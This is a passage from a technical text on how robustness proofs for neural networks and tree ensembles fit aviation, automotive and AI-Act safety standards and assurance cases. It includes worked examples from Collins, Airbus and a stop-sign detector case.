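To verify a loop that contains a camera, engineers would need to describe every image the camera could record in each state of the machine, in any light and weather, and nobody has an exact formula for them. Bak and Tran could run their networks on every relevant combination of rounded inputs because the networks had only five inputs, whereas even a 10 × 10 greyscale image has 256¹⁰⁰ possible versions. Cofer considers perception a strong point of neural networks but also the hardest function to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are difficult to state.

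Engineers can avoid modelling the images by assuming a limit on the camera network's error. Suppose the controller applies a correction of −1.8 times the network's estimate of the car's position. An error of up to 0.1 m changes the correction by up to 0.18 m, so a car within 2 m of the centre is still within 1.98 m a second later. With an error of up to 0.2 m, the car could be 2.16 m away, and the proof fails. The proof therefore works only if the error is at most 0.11 m in every frame. Engineers usually have to rely on tests, not a proof, to show that the network meets this limit.

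## What safety standards ask for and what a proof supplies

Before a manufacturer can put a learned component into a car or an aircraft, someone has to check the evidence for it against a safety standard. Most of these standards require robustness, but a robustness proof usually meets only a small part of that requirement, because "robustness" has a much wider meaning in safety standards than in research on verifiers.

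### What "robustness" means

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, defines robustness as the extent to which software keeps working correctly "despite abnormal inputs and conditions". Its robustness tests cover values outside the permitted range, corrupted data from other systems, missed deadlines and start-up under abnormal conditions.

An epsilon-ball contains almost none of this. In the earlier altitude model, the sensor error can reach 50 m, so a proof around a true altitude of 3,000 m covers readings from 2,950 m to 3,050 m, all of them normal. It doesn't cover a reading of −500 m from a broken sensor, or a missing reading. Computers often store an invalid number as NaN ("not a number"), and a comparison such as "x ≤ 5" is false when x is NaN. In the earlier example with two trees, NaN would fail both tests, so the trees would return −2 and +3 and the model would choose the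 positive class, as it would for a real reading of 6.

A verifier can prove properties of a model's behavior on out-of-range readings if engineers include those readings in the perturbation set. But a few lines of ordinary code that reject them are usually easier to write and verify.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It doesn't cover tree ensembles. ISO's general AI vocabulary defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No evidence could establish that, so ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses narrower properties. One is stability, the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change within a stated domain. Local robustness is a stability property. The standard describes how to select and apply the methods, but leaves the user to choose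 the domain and the size of the change.

The European aviation regulator uses a similar pair of terms. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) defines robustness as maintaining the level of performance "under all foreseeable conditions". For a learned component, it divides robustness into generalisation, meaning performance on new data, and robustness in adverse conditions. Adverse conditions include rare combinations of circumstances, inputs unlike the training data and adversarial examples. The paper defines the stability of a model separately, by a formula:

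‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.

In EASA's notation, δ is the input change and ε is the permitted change in the output. Robustness researchers usually swap the two symbols, so an engineer who copies an ε from a research paper into an EASA document could put an input limit where an output tolerance belongs.

Cofer, who works at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, distinguishes stability from robustness differently. Stability concerns small changes around training points, and robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain, much like the abnormal inputs in DO-178C. The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), from a research project that EASA commissioned, acknowledges that EASA's usage can differ from ISO/IEC standards.

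In aviation, a proof about an epsilon-ball is evidence of stability. If a manufacturer presents it as evidence of robustness, the regulator will probably ask how the system handles fog, snow and broken sensors.

### Assurance levels and formal methods in aviation

The software levels A to D, formally called development assurance levels, depend on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to: catastrophic for A, hazardous for B, major for C and minor for D. The level determines how thorough the development and verification must be. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Pai's missing alert, a minor failure condition, would by itself put the aircraft braking software at level D.

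Like the automotive levels, the aircraft software levels don't measure how often errors occur. Regulations limit the probability of catastrophic failure conditions on large aircraft to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but engineers control software errors by tracing requirements to individual lines of code and running tests that exercise all of the code.

Requirements tracing and code coverage both work badly for neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can achieve 100% coverage of a network's code, because every input passes through every neuron. Coverage is more informative for a tree ensemble written as if-then statements, where tests have to reach every leaf, but it doesn't show that the leaves hold the right values.

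Formal proof is an established alternative for ordinary software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C from 2011, lets manufacturers use it in place of some reviews and tests. It sets three conditions, which a robustness proof doesn't automatically meet:

- **The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.** The ONNX format describes its operations largely in prose and doesn't fix how a computer should round. Engineers would have to supply the missing definition.
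- **The method must be sound, and the manufacturer must justify this.** A good score in a verification competition isn't a justification, especially as several tools there have given wrong answers.
- **The manufacturer must state and justify every assumption.** For most network verifiers, these include exact arithmetic, which the target computer doesn't provide.

DO-333 still requires some tests on the target computer. It also assumes that the manufacturer has a requirement to prove. Engineers can write one for a voting rule or a collision-avoidance advisory. For a neural network that recognises signs in camera images, stability may be the only provable requirement, and proving it doesn't show that the network recognises signs correctly.

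### EASA's stability and robustness objectives

EASA's concept paper sets objectives for each stage of a learned component's development. It distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the version that engineers have converted for the target hardware. The objectives closest to a robustness proof are these:

- **LM-11:** analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, for example by replacing some training data and checking that the new model is similar.
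- **LM-12:** verify the stability of the trained model across the whole operational design domain.
- **LM-13:** verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions.
- **IMP-06:** verify that conversion and optimisation haven't harmed the model's properties.
- **IMP-09 and IMP-10:** verify stability and robustness again, this time for the inference model.

A robustness proof contributes nothing to LM-11, because it concerns one set of weights and not the process that produced them.

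LM-12 is the best match, but it covers the whole domain. Local proofs around test inputs can cover a domain with five features but cannot realistically cover one with ten, as the earlier volume calculation showed. For a network with continuous outputs, a Lipschitz bound is a better way to meet the objective. If the network has Lipschitz constant K, EASA's formula holds everywhere for any δ up to ε / K, so with K = 3 and ε = 0.1, δ can be 0.033. A jump larger than ε rules out a tree regressor, as it did for output stability.

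EASA calls formal methods "promising" for LM-13, but says they appear limited to local evaluations. Its example uses a verifier to look for counterexamples, which engineers would then add to the training data. Used this way, the verifier mainly supplies test cases rather than proofs.

The strongest wording about formal methods concerns IMP-06, for which EASA expects that specific verification methods, "e.g. formal methods", will be necessary. A proof here would show that the converted model behaves like the trained one within stated tolerances. This property differs from local robustness, and few of the tools in the verification competition were built to prove it, although the competition now has a small benchmark of this type.

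EASA would allow Winograd convolution as an optimisation during conversion, provided the manufacturer confirms that it does not affect the model's behaviour. Given Jia and Rinard's results, a manufacturer that relies on a robustness proof should include this method's larger rounding errors in its tolerances.

Many other objectives require evidence that a robustness proof cannot supply. The manufacturer must verify its bounds on how well the model generalises (LM-14), show that its test data cover the operational design domain (DM-08), and address explanations for users and the division of work between people and machine. EASA's definition of an operational design domain includes the distribution of the operating parameters as well as their range, so the manufacturer also needs to know something about the operational profile.

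The concept paper isn't law, but EASA can apply it to individual projects through documents called Certification Review Items. For now, the guidance covers levels C and D for models trained on labelled data, but only level D for models trained on unlabelled data.

### Rules that are still in draft

EASA has started to turn this guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second notice will connect these general specifications to existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second notice would follow in 2026, but EASA's (2026) summary of recent work for a September conference of Asian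 and Pacific regulators lists only the first.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present.

Industry is writing its own standard, with regulators taking part. The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are developing it together, as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first release in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, a supplier can claim to comply only with a draft that may change.

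The first release will cover only levels C and D. Cofer argued in 2023 that simple networks could reach higher levels, even level A, if they had a few well-defined sensor inputs and the manufacturer could justify the claim that they had no unintended behaviour. Formal methods or extremely dense testing could provide that justification. Current verifiers also handle these networks best, so the limit to C and D is due more to a lack of agreed guidance and experience than to a lack of tools.

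The FAA, the US regulator, works case by case. Its first example is Recommended Cruise Level, a small Collins network that suggests altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof among this evidence, which isn't surprising for a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore.

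The FAA has also told industry which characteristics of a trained model it wants requirements for. One is sensitivity, the change in the output for a given change in the input. A verifier can calculate an upper limit on sensitivity, but the other characteristics, such as expected error and the completeness of the data, need statistical evidence. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes the development process too much and the finished product too little. A proof about the deployed model is evidence about the product, so the FAA may give it more weight than a record of how the model was trained.

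### The bearing estimator

In the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023, EASA and Collins tried out formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Staff on the ground use its estimates to plan maintenance. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project showed that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of EASA's objectives, but the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

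The network takes measurements from several sensors over a period of time. Collins gave the verification competition three versions, which Ladner and colleagues describe as convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The benchmark has 62 cases and a combined time limit of six hours, or just under six minutes per case. These networks are much smaller than most camera networks but still have far too many inputs for anyone to cover the domain with small boxes.

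*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Collins team wrote requirements such as stability and monotonicity as mathematical properties of the whole model. Proving these directly was impractical, so the team replaced each one with a set of local properties, one for each point in the test data. They tried to prove each local property with abstract interpretation, then used simulation to search for counterexamples.

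This leaves two gaps. If abstract interpretation fails and the simulation finds no counterexample, the local property remains undecided. Even if every local property holds, the original property could fail between the test points. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how well the local properties replace the original and to bound the error. LM-12 covers the whole operational design domain, so a regulator would need those results before accepting that the local proofs fully satisfy it.

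### Airbus's stress predictor

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Airbus with complete results. Airbus wants to plan each aircraft's maintenance using the loads that aircraft has actually experienced. Physical simulations can calculate the resulting stress in each part, but they take too long for routine use, so a neural network approximates them.

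The network has 216 inputs for loads and 81 outputs for stresses, with two hidden layers of 165 neurons each. Experts on aircraft structures helped to set the property. Each input can change by up to 5% of its value, independently of the others. The permitted change in each output depends on its original value:

- up to 10 in size: the output may change by at most 1
- above 10: the output may change by at most 5%

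A test point passes only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits.

The team checked 1,000 test points in three stages. An attack first looked for counterexamples. CROWN, the method based on linear bounds, then tried to prove the property for the remaining points, and an exact MILP verifier settled the rest. For a network trained for two epochs (passes through the training data), the attack found counterexamples at 442 points, CROWN proved 554 and MILP proved the last 4. The check took 17 seconds, compared with 267 for MILP alone. For a network trained for 500 epochs, the figures were 448, 529 and 23, and the check took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 for MILP alone.

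No point timed out, and MILP alone gave the same totals, so the results are convincing. They also show that verifying a network this size takes little compute. But about 44% of the points failed, and longer training didn't help.

The property may be part of the problem. Suppose a stress equals twice one load minus another, and both loads are 100, so the stress is 100. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 210 − 95 = 115, a change of 15%. A perfect model of this part would therefore fail a 5% limit on the output. That limit is reasonable only if all the loads push the stress in the same direction, or if the loads can't change independently. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking into looser limits.

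The limits also tighten abruptly at an output of 10. An output of 9.9 may change by 1, but an output of 10.1 may change by only about 0.5. Most counterexamples occurred above 10, possibly because of this tightening. The 5% also applies to loads after the engineers have rescaled them. If the rescaling subtracts an average, a load at its average value becomes zero, and 5% of zero allows no change.

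Engineers could set a better limit by starting from the maintenance decision. Suppose the life of a part falls with the fourth power of the stress. A stress 5% higher then shortens the life by about 18%, because 1 / 1.05⁴ is 0.82. A maintenance plan with a 30% margin can tolerate this error. If the margin is 10%, even a network that passes the test at every point isn't accurate enough.

The networks were early prototypes, and Airbus has used the results to improve later versions. As evidence for LM-12, the trial has the same weakness as the Collins trial. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that they verified a finite number of points, not the continuous domain.

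### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, became a full standard in 2022 and covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both to AI. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

ISO 26262 uses "robustness" much as DO-178C does, for software that can respond to abnormal inputs and conditions. For verifying software units, it recommends formal verification at the two strictest integrity levels, C and D, and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. Even at level D, formal verification isn't required, and a manufacturer can choose other methods if it justifies them. Formal verification here means showing that code meets its specification, so a stability proof fits only if the specification includes stability.

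ISO 21448 fits the failures of learned models better. It centers on triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system and lead to a hazard, such as low sun behind a traffic light. Manufacturers have to find such conditions, reduce the risk from those they know, and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. If a verifier finds a counterexample that could really occur, it has found a new triggering condition. A proof for haze up to a certain density shows that no haze in that range will trigger the error on the images in question. But most unknown conditions are scenes that nobody thought of, so they lie outside every perturbation set the engineers specified.

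ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in an AI element. The manufacturer has to derive safety requirements for the AI element, manage its data, verify it and argue that the result is safe. Hawkins's stop-sign case applies the standard.

None of the three standards sets an epsilon, and no single value would make sense, because the right one depends on the sensor and the hazard. None requires formal proof of a network either. ISO's free preview of PAS 8800 shows its scope and definitions, but readers need the paid text to see how it ranks formal verification among the techniques it suggests.

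### General standards for functional safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. For a safety function that operates continuously, SIL 4 allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends formal proof for verifying software at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4.

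That edition also advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 2 and above. This entry concerns software that uses AI to correct faults while it runs, though people sometimes read it as a ban on AI. It doesn't address trained classifiers, and little in the rest of the standard does.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) tries to fill this gap by sorting AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional-safety standards. Class II can't meet them fully, but additional methods can make up the difference. For Class III, no such methods are known. The report also considers how the system uses the AI, since a network that makes a safety decision needs stronger evidence than one supervised by a conventional safety function. A small network whose if-then rules a verifier has proved over its whole domain could reasonably be placed in Class II. The case is much weaker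 for a camera network whose proofs cover only the regions around a few thousand images.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it only provides information. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. Engineers need the current text of the first part to find out whether any requirement mentions formal proof, and it is worth checking that part's status with ISO before citing it.

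UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case and lists topics that the case must address, but it leaves the methods and pass marks largely to the manufacturer. One topic is whether learned functions are acceptably robust to variation in their data. A manufacturer could cite a robustness proof there, but would have to explain why the variation covered by the proof resembles real variation.

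### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Under robustness, it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup systems as one way to do this. The article mentions adversarial examples only under cybersecurity, alongside training-data poisoning. A proof about an epsilon-ball would therefore mostly support the cybersecurity requirement, provided the manufacturer can show that attackers cannot change inputs by more than epsilon.

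The article sets no epsilon and doesn't mention proof. The Act leaves the details to harmonised European standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing. Their draft on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, but only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

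The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft and cars, but EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for those sectors. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response for aviation, so an aircraft manufacturer should follow that proposal more closely than Article 15.

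### The standards compared

In the table, "accepted" means that a manufacturer may use formal proof as evidence but can also use other methods.

| Standard | What it asks about robustness | Formal proof | What it demands that no robustness proof supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Correct operation despite abnormal inputs and conditions | Accepted in place of some reviews and tests | Traceable requirements, and tests on the target computer |
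| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Stability across the operational design domain, and performance in adverse conditions | Accepted, and probably necessary for checking conversions | Representative data, evidence of generalisation, suitable roles for people |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Not final | Not final | Not final, but the plans include data management and validated requirements |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Properties such as stability over a stated domain | The subject of the standard | A domain and a property that suit the application |
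| ISO 26262 | Software that can respond to abnormal inputs | Accepted, and recommended for software units at levels C and D | Hazard analysis, and control of hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 | Acceptable risk from weaknesses in the design | Not required; the paid text settles its place among the methods | A search for unknown triggering conditions, and validation in realistic driving |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Acceptable risk from errors of AI elements | Not required; the paid text settles its ranking | Requirements derived from hazards, and suitable data |
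| IEC 61508 | Software that stays safe when faults occur | Accepted, and highly recommended at SIL 4 | Limits on dangerous failures of the whole safety function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Attention to risks such as adversarial inputs | Not required, since the report only informs | An analysis of how the system uses the AI |
| UL 4600 | Acceptable robustness to variation in data | Accepted | A complete safety case, and monitoring in use |
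| AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience to errors, faults and attacks | Unmentioned | Declared accuracy, and consistent performance throughout the system's life |

A manufacturer should cite a proof as evidence for the narrowest requirement it supports. The claim "The network is robust, as Article 15 requires" is open to an objection the manufacturer can't answer. An assessor can check a narrower claim, such as "For sensor errors of up to 50 m and 2 m/s, the inference model's output changes by no more than the controller tolerates, throughout these listed regions", and that claim could count towards IMP-09.

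## Writing and reviewing the safety argument

Even a carefully worded claim about sensor errors of up to 50 m doesn't show that an aircraft is acceptably safe. Engineers have to connect the claim to a hazard in the assurance case. Reviewers then check each connection, because a sound proof doesn't help if the claim above it doesn't follow from it.

### How a proof enters an argument

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly developed in 1998, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026). A GSN diagram is a tree in which claims are called goals, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and the evidence at the bottom is called a solution. Engineers can also attach context, justifications and assumptions. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated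 statement that is taken as true in the argument. A hollow diamond marks a goal that still needs work.

Take the earlier model that must warn the crew when the true altitude is below 300 m. Its argument might contain these elements:

- **Goal:** The model warns the crew whenever the true altitude is below 300 m.
- **Strategy:** Allow for sensor error by requiring a warning at a higher measured altitude.
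- **Assumption:** The altitude reading is never wrong by more than 50 m.
- **Justification:** The error budget for calibration, noise and delay adds up to 50 m.
- **Lower goal:** The model gives a warning at every measured altitude below 350 m.
- **Solution:** A verifier's proof of this rule for the deployed model.

The proof supports only the lower goal. If the sensor maker's figures cover just 95% of readings, the assumption is false and the argument no longer supports the top goal, although the proof is still valid. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a verification result supports one goal and expert opinion supports the goals beside it.

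### The AMLAS pattern

AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, provides GSN patterns for a learned component. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping:** identify the system safety requirements that the component has to meet.
2. **Requirements:** translate them into requirements that engineers can check on a model.
3. **Data:** collect separate data for development, internal testing and verification.
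4. **Learning:** train candidate models and select one.
5. **Verification:** check the model independently of the people who developed it.
6. **Deployment:** integrate the model into the system and monitor it in use.

The pattern for the second stage splits the claim about the model into performance and robustness requirements. Performance means measured quantities such as accuracy. Robustness means performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it, such as those produced by flooded roads or sensor failure. A proof about an epsilon-ball can therefore support only a small part of the robustness requirements, and it can't replace evidence of performance.

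Each requirement needs to be verified by testing, formal proof or both. Engineers who use a proof must justify that the formal property represents the requirement. They must also show that the verified model behaves like the real one and that the proof's assumptions hold. AMLAS names this last goal but doesn't develop it, so the evidence about rounding, conversion and preprocessing described earlier belongs there. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof for pixel changes below 0.06 does little to show how a network will perform in rain.

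### The stop-sign case

In his report for BSI, Hawkins applies these stages to the self-driving car that has to obey stop signs. The system's safety analysis gives the learned component three requirements:

- It must correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not report one. (The wording is ambiguous, but it presumably means that the component must be right in more than 99% of such frames.)
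- It must locate each sign to within 1.2 m.

Hawkins replaces all three with a single performance requirement, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. For robustness, the model must keep this score over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. As evidence, he reports that the selected model, "Model 3b", reached 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 when assessed with DeepCert.

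The case illustrates one pass through the process, so it is incomplete, but it is a good exercise for a reviewer, who should first check which model produced the evidence. Hawkins's component is a YOLO detector that draws boxes around signs. Paterson and colleagues also had a model 3B in the DeepCert study, but it sorted small pictures of German speed-limit signs into seven classes. It drew no boxes, and its data included no stop signs. The haze curve probably comes from that classifier, in which case it shows accuracy, not mAP, and supports no claim about the detector. In a real project, a checksum of the tested model would confirm which model was used.

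### Average precision and missed frames

Suppose the curve did come from the detector. A detector gives each bounding box a confidence score, and the car uses only boxes above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of signs found, but usually lowers precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. *Synthetica* (2024) explains that average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

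A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false boxes, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the model requirement but violates the 95% requirement. A higher score wouldn't guarantee 95% either, because average precision covers all thresholds and the car uses only one. A detector with a score of 0.98 could still miss a fifth of all signs if engineers set its threshold too high.

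Averaging over classes can hide even more. With 43 classes, a detector that scores 0.92 on 42 of them and 0.10 on stop signs has an mAP of 0.90. Hawkins's wording refers to detecting a stop sign, so engineers should report the score for stop signs alone.

The location requirement has a different problem, because a box can be correct under mAP and still give a large distance error. Correctness depends on the box's overlap with the true box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the car judges distance by the sign's apparent size, a box that is 10% too small in each direction makes a sign at 80 m seem almost 89 m away. The overlap is still 0.81, well above the common pass mark of 0.5. Keeping the error below 1.2 m would take an overlap of about 0.97.

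Hawkins asks engineers to show that a box that fails the mAP criterion also violates the distance requirement. The argument depends on the converse, that any box that violates the distance requirement also fails the mAP criterion. Otherwise, a detector can pass the mAP criterion with boxes that are too inaccurate for the car.

False detections also need their own test, because a dataset in which every image contains a sign can't measure how often they occur on empty roads. At ten frames per second, an error rate of 1% on empty roads would produce 360 false stop signs per hour, which the rest of the system would have to filter out.

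Engineers can avoid translating the 95% requirement into mAP by testing it directly, at the threshold the car will use. They can test the detector on one randomly chosen frame from each of 59 independent approaches. If it is right in all 59, they can claim a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, provided the approaches have similar numbers of frames. They would still need a limit on consecutive misses, since the errors may all fall on the same few signs.

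### Haze and fog

DeepCert mixes the same share h of haze colour into every pixel. In real fog, this share depends on distance. By Koschmieder's law, the standard optical model that Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use to simulate fog, an object at distance d has a haze level of

h = 1 − e^(−βd),

where β measures the density of the fog. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) assigns values of β to four grades of fog. Taking them as values per metre, the formula gives these haze levels:

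| Fog | β | Haze level of a sign at 80 m | Distance at which the haze level is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.03 | 0.91 | 23 m |
| Moderate | 0.06 | 0.99 | 12 m |
| Heavy | 0.09 | 0.999 | 8 m |
| Very heavy | 0.12 | 0.9999 | 6 m |

For a sign at 80 m, evidence up to a haze level of 0.5 therefore covers only fog with β up to about 0.0087, or a visibility of roughly 350 m. That doesn't include even light fog on this scale, so the evidence falls far short of Hawkins's requirement, which includes "high" fog.

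The engineers could restrict the car to thinner fog, a kind of change Hawkins suggests, or make it drive more slowly. If the car can reliably see a sign only from 23 m away, takes one second to react and brakes gently at 3 m/s², it must approach at no more than about 33 km/h to stop within that distance.

Uniform haze is a reasonable model of fog for a close-up of a sign, since the whole sign is at nearly the same distance, but a poor one for a full camera frame, where the detector has to find the sign among nearer and more distant objects. Better simulations can also differ from real fog in ways that affect a detector. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on simulated fog and then on real fog. At the usual learning rate, these detectors did worse in real fog than detectors trained on real fog alone. At ten times that rate, they did slightly better. The safety argument therefore needs some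 tests in real fog, if only to show that the simulation predicts their results.

Hawkins also says that verification should show the component to be no less capable in fog than a competent human driver. The haze curve includes no human results, so it can't show this. An experiment with people, like the one by Hu and colleagues, would provide that comparison.

There is even less evidence for the other conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some can't occur, but his 52,000 images would average only about 30 per combination, spread over 43 classes of sign. Levels such as "med" rain also need a physical definition before anyone can test or prove a claim about them.

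### German images and British roads

The training images come from German roads, although Hawkins's data requirements call for British signs. The engineers removed signs that don't exist in Britain, but the data still lacks some British signs, and the detector might mistake one of those for a stop sign.

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* that models often perform much worse in a new region, even on signs that nominally mean the same thing. Stop signs may be an easier case, because both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP". But the surroundings differ, and British cars drive on the left, so signs tend to appear in other parts of the frame.

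The dataset may not include the signs' surroundings. Its size matches GTSRB, a German benchmark with 43 classes and 51,839 images, each cropped closely around a sign. Such images suit a classifier, but they can't be used to test whether a detector finds signs in a street scene. The argument needs full frames from British roads, and the 59 approaches should come from those roads.

### What a proof would add to the average

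An average over a dataset can hide how errors are distributed. Suppose engineers test a network at ten haze densities and it classifies 90% of the images correctly at each. The failures could be a different tenth of the images each time, so that the network misclassifies every image at one of the densities. Proving for each image that the network classifies it correctly throughout the range of densities rules this out. The proof also covers the densities between the tested ones, where testing missed the error on the truck photograph.

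For traffic signs, Paterson and colleagues ran the verifier only on the two smallest networks, which classified 81.6% and 84.7% of clear images correctly. Model 3B, a larger network, classified 98.4% correctly, but they tested it without running the verifier. The published evidence therefore contains no proof for a network that reaches 90% accuracy even in clear weather. Current verifiers could probably handle Model 3B, because a single number determines the haze.

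mAP is a property of a whole dataset, so no verifier can prove it for one image. Engineers would have to prove a condition on each frame, for example that at least one box keeps the right class, a score above the threshold and enough overlap at every density up to 0.5. They could then report the share of frames for which the proof succeeds. This share is a statistic, like certified accuracy, so engineers would still need as many independent signs as they would without the proofs.

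The proofs must also use a sensible range of haze densities. Both of the larger convolutional networks classified an image of pure haze as a 50 km/h sign. For a real 50 km/h sign, a verifier might therefore prove that the network classifies it correctly at every density up to 1, even though the sign is no longer visible at 1.

Proofs and tests may share a weakness, so having both may strengthen the argument less than it appears to. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes that diverse evidence need not provide independent support. An error in the haze formula or the image labels would affect both the proofs and the tests. Tests in real fog with newly labelled images would be much more independent.

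### Claims that the evidence can support

The table gives suitable wording for four kinds of proof, using examples from earlier sections.

| Evidence | Supportable claim | Typical overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Local proofs | "For 6,604 of these 10,000 test images, this network returns the labelled class whenever no pixel value changes by more than 2/255. The verifier timed out on 658 others." | "The network is proved robust to changes of 2/255." |
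| Smoothing certificate | "For this image, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 returns the same class everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of 1.16. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate." | "The classifier is guaranteed to be right under attack." |
| Tree proof | "For every reading in these boxes, this ensemble, with the thresholds and leaf values stored in the product, gives a warning if the measured altitude is below 350 m." | "The model always warns the crew below 300 m." |
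| Closed-loop proof | "If the car starts within 1.5 m of the centre, wind moves it by at most 0.2 m per second, and measurements are exact and immediate, it stays within 2 m." | "The car can't leave its lane." |

The overclaim about local proofs omits 1,646 images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. It also presents a result about the listed images as if it applied to all images.

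For smoothing, the overclaim is treating stability as correctness. Cullen and colleagues imagine a random classifier that picks one class with probability 0.75, whatever the input. With σ = 0.5, the formula still gives every image a radius of about 0.34.

The overstated claim about trees leaves out sensor error. If the true altitude is 295 m and the sensor reads 60 m too high, the measured altitude is 355 m and the proved rule doesn't require a warning. The overstated claim about the closed loop leaves out the conditions on wind and measurements. In the earlier example, a one-second delay was enough to take the car outside its limits.

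### Checking the assumptions in operation

AMLAS requires engineers to monitor the key assumptions while the system runs and to plan what happens when one fails. In its example, a pedestrian detector is suitable only for daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Hawkins's car can similarly reject frames that are too dark or noisy or that show signs of camera damage. Engineers should count rejected frames as misses unless the car responds safely to the rejection.

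For a model with a few physical inputs, the software needs only a few comparisons to check whether a reading lies inside the proved boxes. Checking the sensor error is harder. If two altimeters are each supposed to be within 50 m of the true altitude, a disagreement of more than 100 m proves that at least one has failed. But the same fault could affect both, so they could agree and still be wrong.

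The direct check would reject nearly every camera frame, because almost none lies inside a proved ball. Engineers have to monitor something simpler, such as visibility, and the monitor will sometimes be wrong. Suppose fog exceeds the proved limit during 2% of driving time and the monitor misses 5% of that foggy time. The car drives outside the limit undetected for 0.1% of driving time, and the safety argument has to include that risk. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a way to connect such run-time evidence to the claims in a safety case for an object detector.

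After release, engineers need to check whether the safety argument's assumptions still hold. Hawkins suggests that the car could use its GPS location to judge how likely a stop sign is. The map of stop signs used for this could also reveal missed detections. If a car passes a mapped stop sign without detecting it, the manufacturer can retrieve the camera frames and investigate. Some of these reports will be due to errors in the map.

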